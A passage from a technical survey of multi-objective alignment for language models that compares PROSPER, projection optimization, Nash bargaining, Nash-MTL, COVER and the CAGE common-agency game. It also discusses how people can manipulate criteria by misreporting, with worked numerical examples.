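PROSPER leads in three of the four columns and is a close second in the fourth. Without the adjustments, the 7B model improved from 42.4 to 49.2 on Arena-Hard and from 37.1 to 55.4 on AlpacaEval. Its average on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following fell from 72.6 to 71.7.

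The RLCF row comes from Zhang and colleagues' own version of that method. The 7B model released by RLCF's developers scores 28.1 on adjusted AlpacaEval instead of 17.2, which cuts PROSPER's lead there from 20 points to under 10. Zhang and colleagues trained only on the pairs of answers with the largest differences in win rate. They used Arena-Hard to decide how strict this filter should be, so the Arena-Hard scores are probably slightly too high. They list only one random seed, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

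In a separate test on 500 new prompts, the 7B model beat the untrained model about three quarters of the time and RLCF about two thirds of the time. The judge had also guided the 7B model's training. The test averaged over checklist items, so it does not show whether the model improved on its worst item, as PROSPER is designed to make it do.

The simplified versions give only limited evidence about the worst-criterion rule, because asking for a single judgment changes the quality of the feedback as well as how the method combines it. RLCF averages over items, but it scores answers one at a time instead of comparing them. The most informative test would keep the same item-by-item comparisons and average them, but none of the methods in the table does this.

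Replacing the adversarial rival with the reference model lowers performance by 0.6 to 4.0 points. The adversarial rival was weak in these experiments, though, because Zhang and colleagues sampled only two answers from the reference model to estimate each win rate, so the worst rival was a weighted choice between those two. More samples would make the rival stronger but require more comparisons, which already took up most of the computing time. Per round, judging took about 50 hours on 16 processors, while writing the answers took 2 hours on the same machines and updating the model took 3 hours on 8.

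### Projecting rewards onto a target set

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, also use target sets to train language models, but they assume that each criterion has a reward function that gives every answer a score, with comparisons following the Bradley-Terry model. They combine the rewards rⱼ of the different criteria by a *power mean*,

(Σ αⱼrⱼˢ)^(1/s), with s ≤ 1,

where the weights αⱼ add up to one. If s = 1, this is a weighted average, and lower values of s give more influence to low rewards. With equal weights, rewards of 1 and 4 have a power mean of 2.5 for s = 1 and 1.6 for s = −1. As s goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest reward, 1.

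The target set contains all reward vectors whose power mean reaches a chosen level. The developer trains the model to bring its average rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, as close to this set as possible. As in Blackwell's method, the gap between the current average and the nearest point in the set gives a weight for each criterion. The developer then solves an ordinary weighted-sum problem and repeats the process with new weights.

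This requires no further training if the developer already has one model trained on each criterion. The best model for a weighted sum gives each answer a probability proportional to the product of its probabilities under the separate models, each raised to the power of its criterion's weight. When groups of users weigh the criteria differently, the developer can extend the method to look for a model close to the overlap of their target sets.

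The method's main drawback is that it assumes each criterion has a reward. If a judge's verdicts on accuracy form an evenly balanced cycle, the fitted rewards are equal and the method treats the answers as equally accurate. PROSPER would still take into account that each answer loses to another.

Power means also need a meaningful zero, but comparisons show only differences in reward. Xiong and Singh address this by assuming that a known base model has the same average reward on every criterion. That is a strong assumption if the base model is, say, very polite but often wrong. PROSPER avoids it by using win rates, which have a natural midpoint of one half but don't show how large a difference is.

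### When the worst criterion is trivial or noisy

Suppose one checklist item is whether the answer is in English, and every answer is. The judge scores every comparison on this item at one half, so the item's value is one half whatever β is. This does no harm early in training. The model starts out identical to the reference model, so its average score is one half on every item, and the adversarial rival lowers the value of any item on which the answers differ to below one half.

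But once the model's values on all the other items rise above one half, the English item becomes the worst one. Every answer has the same win rate on it, so the regression's target is no change. Training on that prompt then stops, even if the answers could still become much more accurate. The original Blackwell winner doesn't have this problem, because an unrestricted rival can copy the model and hold it to one half on every criterion. Penalizing the rival makes values above one half possible, so a trivial item can become the worst one.

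Unreliable items cause a different problem. Suppose a model's true value is 0.6 on all ten items, and the judge's comparisons measure nine of them exactly. If the estimate for the tenth is equally likely to be too high or too low, that item will appear worst half the time. When it does, errors in the judge's verdicts on that item affect which answers become more likely. In an equally weighted average, the same item would always have a tenth of the weight.

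Gupta and Kumar's results suggest that this matters in practice. They also had their judges grade summaries from 1 to 5, and calculated how wide a range of grades must be to contain the human grade at least 90 per cent of the time. For relevance, the range averaged about three grades. For fluency it was nearly all five, so the judge's grade was almost no help in predicting the human one. Reliability depended more on the criterion than on the judge. Gupta and Kumar attribute the fluency result to nearly all the summaries being fluent, so a criterion on which answers hardly differ can also be noisy.

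Zhang and colleagues' procedure gives some protection against trivial or unreliable items. Repeating each comparison ten times reduces random error, but not consistent bias. The filter removes pairs whose win rates are equal, so an item on which everything ties wastes a prompt without pushing the model in a wrong direction. But the filter can also select pairs whose win rates differ a lot only by chance. The benchmark gains suggest that these problems did not outweigh the benefits on this data, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how often a trivial or unreliable item was the worst one.

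Their rule also ignores how important each criterion is, so a missing joke counts as much as a false statement if the model's win rate is equally low on both. The rule seems safest for a short list of criteria that all matter. *MINT* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversations about emotional support and price negotiation, using just two objectives, making progress on a task and handling the other person's emotions. It describes selecting by the lower score as a targeted remedy for neglecting one objective, not as a general improvement.

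For longer checklists, a developer could cap the weight of each item, for example at one third. The worst case against any given rival would then be the average of the three lowest scores, and no single item could determine the training on a prompt. The formula for the rival would still apply, but the developer would have to check every group of three items, or 120 groups for a checklist of ten.

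## Criteria as players: bargaining and competing incentives

In the preference games behind the von Neumann and Blackwell winners, the players choose alternatives. Another approach makes each criterion a player with its own payoff, so the comfort player's payoff is higher when the policy is more comfortable, and the speed player's is higher when it is faster. Game theory can then be used to work out what these players would settle on. Wierzbicki (1992) observed in *Multiple Criteria Games* that game theorists usually either reduce several criteria to one number or add players to represent them, and thought that in many cases neither was justified.

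In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Multicriteria Decision Making*, Forgó (1984) studied how to choose one alternative from a list when each has a numerical score on every criterion. Around the same time, Ferenc Szidarovszky and Lucien Duckstein used game theory to balance conflicting aims in running mines threatened by underground water. Bargaining theory, which John Nash founded in 1950, is the natural tool for such problems.

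### Three bargaining solutions

A *bargaining problem* consists of a *feasible set*, which contains every list of payoffs the players can reach together, and a *disagreement point*, which lists their payoffs if they fail to agree. The three policies scored earlier on comfort and speed were A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.7, 0.6). If the carmaker can use lotteries, and a lottery's score is the average of its policies' scores weighted by their probabilities, the feasible set contains every weighted average of these three points and anything worse. In this example, the disagreement point is (0, 0).

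The *Nash solution* maximizes the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. Here that solution is C, with a product of 0.42. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives every player the same fraction of the largest gain that player could get, and makes this fraction as large as possible. The *egalitarian solution* gives every player the same gain and makes it as large as possible. Here the largest possible gain is 1 on both criteria, so the last two solutions coincide, with a gain of 7/11 on each. The carmaker can achieve this by choosing C with probability 10/11 and B with probability 1/11.

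The table shows how the solutions respond to changes in the problem. All scores are in the original units, with comfort first.

| Problem | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.70, 0.60) | (0.64, 0.64) | (0.64, 0.64) |
| Unit of comfort changed so that its scores triple | (0.70, 0.60) | (0.64, 0.64) | (0.28, 0.84) |
| A removed | (0.70, 0.60) | (0.50, 0.71) | (0.64, 0.64) |
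| D = (1, 0.5) added | (1.00, 0.50) | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Disagreement point moved to (0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0.50) | (0.79, 0.42) | (0.83, 0.33) |

Tripling the comfort scores triples both every product and the largest possible gain in comfort, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions use the same lotteries as before. The egalitarian solution must now equalize the speed score and three times the original comfort score, so it chooses C with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6.

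Nash derived his solution from four conditions. The solution must be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other feasible point is better for one player and at least as good for the rest. It must treat the players alike if the problem is symmetric. It must not depend on the units or zero points of the payoffs. If the feasible set shrinks but still contains the chosen point, the choice must stay the same. Economists often call this last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it concerns removing options and differs from Arrow's condition of the same name, so we call it *contraction independence*.

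To prove this, we can choose units so that the point with the highest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because moving slightly from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product. The larger set of all nonnegative payoff pairs adding up to at most 2 is symmetric, so its only Pareto-optimal point that treats the players alike is (1, 1). The real feasible set lies inside this larger one and contains (1, 1), so by contraction independence the choice is the same. In the example, the new units turn C into (1, 1), A into (1.43, 0) and B into (0, 1.67).

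Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to contraction independence in 1975. When the carmaker adds policy D, at least as much speed becomes possible at every level of comfort, but the Nash solution moves from C to D and speed falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with a *monotonicity* condition, which requires that no player end up with less when the feasible set expands and each player's largest possible gain stays the same. For two players, only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution meets this condition and Nash's other three conditions.

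The drawback is that alternatives that are never chosen can affect the result. The Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery never picks A, but removing A lowers the largest possible gain in comfort from 1 to 0.7, and comfort falls from 0.64 to 0.50. Rescaling each criterion so that the best alternative gets 1 had the same weakness.

The egalitarian solution passes both of these tests. Kalai showed in 1977 that it is the only symmetric solution in which no other feasible point is better for everyone and no player loses when the feasible set expands. But it requires a shared unit, so someone has to decide how much comfort equals a given amount of speed.

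### When no one can walk away

In a wage negotiation, the disagreement point is usually a fact, such as what each side would earn during a strike. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) defines the disagreement point as each player's fallback if there is no agreement, and notes that a better fallback strengthens a player's position. Comfort and speed have no fallback, because the carmaker still has to install something if it cannot reconcile them.

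Someone therefore has to choose the disagreement point. Moving it from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) shifts all three solutions towards comfort. The second point would be reasonable if the carmaker's current policy had those scores and the carmaker could keep it.

A new product has no current version, so an analyst might use the worst available score on each criterion as the disagreement point. The result then depends on bad alternatives. Suppose the carmaker adds a policy that scores −1 on comfort and 0 on speed. Nobody would install it, but it moves the disagreement point to (−1, 0) and the Nash solution from (0.70, 0.60) to about (0.38, 0.79), which makes the chosen car less comfortable.

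Minimum acceptable scores are another possibility. Wierzbicki describes methods in which, instead of weights, the user sets a *reference point*, a level to aim for on each criterion. One method maximizes the smallest gain over the reference point plus a small multiple of the sum of the gains, which is almost the egalitarian solution. He proves that by moving the reference point, the user can reach any Pareto-optimal outcome whose trade-offs between criteria stay within a fixed bound. So choosing this point, like choosing the minimum scores in a target set, takes as much judgment as choosing weights.

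The disagreement point also explains how the Nash solution avoids a dictator criterion without a shared unit. It gives each criterion a meaningful zero, which turns the scores into ratio scales, and on such scales the carmaker can rank by products. The players can have unequal weights too. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) credits Kalai with this version, which maximizes

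Σ pᵢ log(uᵢ − dᵢ),

where pᵢ is the weight of player i, uᵢ its payoff and dᵢ its payoff at the disagreement point. In the original problem, C is the solution for any weight on comfort between 0.4 and 0.7, if the two weights add up to one.

### Bargaining over training steps

The Nash solution always maximizes some weighted sum as well. In the original problem, C has the highest total if we give comfort a weight of 1/0.7 and speed a weight of 1/0.6. Each weight is one divided by the criterion's gain, so criteria with smaller gains get larger weights. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to train one model on several tasks.

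Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. The *gradient* gᵢ for task i is the direction in which a small step would improve that task fastest. A step Δ gives the task a gain of approximately gᵢ·Δ, the inner product of the two. Navon and colleagues' method, Nash-MTL, treats the tasks as players who bargain over a step of limited length. If they fail to agree, the parameters stay unchanged and every gain is zero.

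Maximizing the product of the gains leads to the step

Δ = Σ αᵢgᵢ, with αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ·Δ),

up to a factor that only changes its length. The method is still a weighted sum of gradients, but it recalculates the weights as training goes on. The solution requires that the gradients be linearly independent, which Navon and colleagues assume unless the model has already reached a point where no small step can help every task.

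Suppose the first task's gradient is (3, 0) and the second's is (−0.6, 0.8). The table compares two ways to choose a step of length one.

| Direction | Gain on task 1 | Gain on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the gradients | 2.85 | −0.32 |
| Nash-MTL | 1.34 | 0.45 |

The plain sum follows the first task because its gradient is longer. Nash-MTL would give the same direction if the first gradient were (1, 0), so measuring a task's performance in different units does not change the step.

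Navon and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on several multi-task learning benchmarks. These results may not carry over to language models trained by reinforcement learning, because those models produce their own training data and the gradients are noisy estimates.

### Cross-objective interference

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, included Nash-MTL among nine methods for training language models on several objectives. They use the term *cross-objective interference* when one objective improves while another falls from its peak during training by more than both the usual noise and 15 per cent of its range.

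On a set of mathematics problems, the objectives were accuracy, clarity and conciseness. On two versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak under Nash-MTL and every other existing method, except one that failed to learn. On Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, Nash-MTL improved all three objectives, while accuracy fell 20 points from its peak under an equally weighted sum of the objectives. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

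Bargaining did no better on a test of following instructions. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Objective | Equally weighted sum | Nash-MTL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.715 (0.032) | 0.628 (0.307) |
| Following instructions | 0.693 (0.039) | 0.674 (0.072) |
| Conciseness | 0.904 (0.027) | 0.961 (0.024) |

Nash-MTL was slightly ahead on conciseness but behind on the other two objectives, and its helpfulness score varied enormously between runs. That score was only a word count capped at 150, so this part of the test measured the balance between long and short answers.

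Conflicting gradients, the problem Nash-MTL addresses, do not seem to have been the main cause of the interference. Lu and Jiang measured the angles between the gradients on three models and found little conflict. Yet training on several objectives clearly hurt accuracy. The basic Qwen2.5 model ended 14.1 points below its peak accuracy when trained on the equally weighted sum of all three objectives, compared with 5.9 points when trained on accuracy alone.

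The conciseness reward may partly explain this. It compares each answer's length with the average for all earlier training answers, so the standard gets stricter as answers get shorter. With equal weights, answers shrank from 989 tokens to 113. Each step could have looked like a fair bargain between the current objectives, even as the model moved towards answers too short for careful reasoning.

Lu and Jiang also derive a condition for improvement in a single step. If s is the combined score that training maximizes and r is an objective's reward, a small step of size η changes the average of r by about

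η × Cov(r, s),

where Cov is the covariance among the model's current answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. An objective improves if answers with a high combined score also tend to do well on that objective. This is useful for a single step but does not predict the whole course of training. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell even though its covariance was negative on fewer than one per cent of prompts.

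Their own method, COVER, increases an objective's weight when a similar covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 14.9 to 10.1 points. This improvement came with a decision to give accuracy priority. By the end, accuracy had 74 per cent of the total weight, and the conciseness score had fallen from 0.959 to 0.859.

### Criteria that pay for influence

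Nash bargaining assumes that the players can make a binding agreement. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the criteria compete. In economics, a *common-agency game* has several principals who each offer payments to the same agent, as when several manufacturers pay one shop to promote their products. In the paper's method, CAGE, the principals are criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the agent is a language model.

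The game takes place each time the model is about to write a token, which is a word or part of a word. Let rᵢ be the probability that the original model gives to candidate i. A criterion with score qᵢ for that candidate and weight w values it at vᵢ = wqᵢ, and offers a payment yᵢ between 0 and vᵢ. If Yᵢ is the total payment from all criteria, the model chooses the probabilities πᵢ that maximize

Σ πᵢYᵢ − τ KL(π‖r),

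where τ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. The solution makes πᵢ proportional to rᵢ exp(Yᵢ/τ), the same kind of formula as for the penalized rival in PROSPER. Each criterion's payoff is

Σ πᵢ(vᵢ − yᵢ).

When a criterion offers a larger payment for a candidate, the model is more likely to pick that candidate, but the criterion keeps less if it does. In equilibrium, no criterion can do better by changing its own payments. The program looks for the equilibrium by computing each criterion's best payments while holding the others' latest payments fixed, and repeating this until the payments hardly change. This process may not converge, but Chen and colleagues prove that if it does, the result satisfies the first-order conditions for an equilibrium.

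Suppose the original model gives two candidates equal probability, and τ = 1. Helpfulness values them at 10 and 0, and harmlessness values them at 0 and 6. In equilibrium, helpfulness offers 5.84 for the first candidate, harmlessness offers 4.68 for the second, and the model picks the first with probability 0.76.

### What the payments add to a weighted sum

Chen and colleagues state a theorem that the equilibrium maximizes

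Σ πᵢQᵢ − Jτ KL(π‖r) − J c(π),

where Qᵢ is the sum of all the criteria's values for candidate i and J is the number of criteria. The term c(π) is the largest value of −τ log(πᵢ/rᵢ), so it becomes large if any candidate's probability falls far below its original level. If the theorem were right, the game would amount to a weighted sum with two penalties that grow with the number of criteria. Chen and colleagues interpret the penalties as protection against moving too far from the original model and losing variety.

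The formula gives the wrong answer in the example. Its maximum is at a probability of 0.5 for each candidate, which requires total payments of zero. But it cannot be an equilibrium for nobody to pay, because helpfulness would then have a payoff of 5 and could raise it to 0.88 × 8, or about 7, by offering 2 for the first candidate.

The proof has two gaps. It drops a term as if it were constant, but the term depends on π. It also minimizes the total payments, requiring only that the totals be nonnegative, while the game requires each criterion's payments to be nonnegative. The second gap causes the error in this example. With only one criterion, the formula is correct.

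The proof that the equilibrium exists and is unique uses yet another objective, which omits the factor J and gives a probability of 0.69. A further theorem, on stability under small changes in the scores, requires τ to be so large relative to the scores that no criterion would pay anything.

We can find out what the game does by working out a criterion's best payments directly. Let u be its payoff. Setting the derivative to zero for each candidate it pays for gives

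vᵢ − yᵢ = u + τ.

The criterion therefore pays only the amount by which its value for a candidate exceeds u + τ, and pays nothing for candidates below that threshold. At least one candidate is always below it, because a criterion that paid for every candidate would keep exactly u + τ whichever one the model picked, and its payoff would be u + τ instead of u.

The game is thus a weighted sum in which each criterion ignores differences among candidates below its threshold. Suppose harmlessness is the only criterion, it assigns values of 10, 3 and 0 to three equally likely candidates, and τ is again 1. The threshold is about 7.7, so harmlessness pays only for the best candidate, and the model is equally likely to pick either of the other two. An ordinary weighted sum with the same penalty would make the middle candidate twenty times as likely as the worst one. A developer would usually want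 a harmlessness criterion to distinguish a slightly rude answer from a dangerous one, even when a better answer is available.

Dividing a criterion into parts also changes the result. The table returns to the example with two candidates.

| Method | Probability of the candidate that helpfulness favors |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with the same τ | 0.98 |
| Game | 0.76 |
| Game with helpfulness divided into two identical criteria of half the weight | 0.61 |

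When helpfulness is split into two halves, their total value stays the same, but each half pays less because it benefits from the other's payments. Economists call this free-riding. A weighted sum would give the same result before and after the split.

Both effects occur because payments are costly to the criteria. A manufacturer has good reason to save money, but harmlessness has no money and nobody receives its payments, so no benefit offsets the influence it gives up. Moderation may still be useful if the scores are unreliable, but a developer can get a more moderate weighted sum by raising τ.

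### Test results for CAGE

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, using the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. The score for a token was its log probability under a reward model trained on one criterion, minus its log probability under the original model. This score can be negative, so the program has to shift it or cut it off somehow to leave room for a payment between zero and the criterion's value.

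The table gives two measures. *Hypervolume* is the size of the region of helpfulness and harmlessness scores that a method matches or exceeds as the weights vary. The *mean inner product* is the average weighted sum of the scores.

| Measure | CAGE | MOD | GenARM | PARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 261 | 114 | 111 | 103 |
| Mean inner product | 0.795 | 0.513 | 0.506 | 0.502 |

CAGE beats the best of the other methods by 129 per cent on hypervolume and 55 per cent on the mean inner product. Chen and colleagues claim improvements of more than 200 and 150 per cent, but they seem to have given the new scores as percentages of the old ones. CAGE also led when the same reward models guided a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, with a hypervolume of 356 against 262 for GenARM.

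In a second test, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humor as criteria, the advantage nearly disappeared. Hypervolume was 7.26, compared with 7.17 for GenARM, and the mean inner product was 0.723, compared with 0.684. GenARM did better when only harmlessness and humor had any weight.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the game. GenARM and CAGE use the same reward models, but GenARM adds their weighted log-probabilities directly to those of the original model. CAGE divides the payments by τ = 0.1, which can give a reward model up to ten times as much influence. Stronger guidance alone might produce much of the gain. A fairer test would add the same scores with the same τ but no game, which none of the three rival methods does. The mean inner product is itself a weighted sum, so maximizing it directly would be another natural comparison.

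CAGE needs no training beyond the reward models, and the user can change the weights at any time. But solving a game for every token is slow. Generating an answer took 67 seconds on average, compared with 22 for GenARM and 14 for PARM.

### People who can misreport

Describing criteria as players can suggest more than the mathematics contains, because criteria have no interests and cannot lie. In *Beyond Compromise* (2026), for example, a "coherent coalition" is the set of objectives for which a particular token is better than expected, and it involves no agreement among them.

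The people who define, weight or score the criteria do have interests. Suppose each criterion has its own engineer, who ranks the three driving policies on it as in the original table. The company compares A with B by majority, then compares the winner with C. A beats B on comfort and safety, then C beats A on speed and safety. The comfort engineer wants a comfortable car, but C is the least comfortable policy. If this engineer falsely ranks B above A, B wins the first comparison. B then beats C on comfort and speed, so the company installs B, the second most comfortable policy.

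Changing the voting rule cannot remove this problem in general. The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, covers rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings. If at least three alternatives can win and people may have any ranking, either one person is a dictator or someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

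One proof uses Arrow's theorem. Suppose nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking and the rule picks any alternative that everyone ranks first. We can compare x and y by moving both to the top of everyone's ranking, keeping each person's order between them, and seeing which one the rule picks. These comparisons produce a ranking that meets Arrow's other conditions, so there must be a dictator.

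The theorem applies to criteria only if the people who report the rankings care about the result. If the company measures noise with a meter and anyone can repeat the measurement, the comfort engineer cannot easily lie. The risk of false reports is greater when criteria depend on judgment, or when a supplier tests its own product.

Rules that use numerical scores and lotteries can also be manipulated. Under the Nash solution, an engineer who wants more comfort could claim that the carmaker's current policy scores 0.5 on comfort when it scores 0. The false score would move the disagreement point and raise comfort from 0.70 to 0.75. In CAGE, whoever writes the list of criteria could reduce the influence of helpfulness by dividing it into parts.

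Choosing a random person's favorite, one of the lotteries discussed earlier, never rewards misreporting, but it ignores good compromises. Gibbard showed in 1977 that if a lottery depends only on rankings and nobody can raise their expected utility by misreporting, it must be a mixture of rules that each either depend on one person alone or allow only two outcomes.

Exaggeration is easier to prevent when people disagree about a single number. Suppose three managers have to set the weight on comfort in a choice between comfort and speed, and each prefers a weight closer to their own ideal. Their ideals are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If the company takes the average, the manager who wants 0.6 can raise the weight from 0.43 to 0.53 by asking for 0.9. If the company takes the median, the weight is 0.5, and no manager can move it closer to their ideal by exaggerating.

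With three criteria, the managers have to agree on two weights, and the third follows because the weights add up to one. Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that the median's advantage does not generally extend to such cases. If the managers may have any quadratic preferences over the possible weights and the rule's results vary in at least two dimensions, any rule that is not dictatorial can give some manager a reason to misreport.
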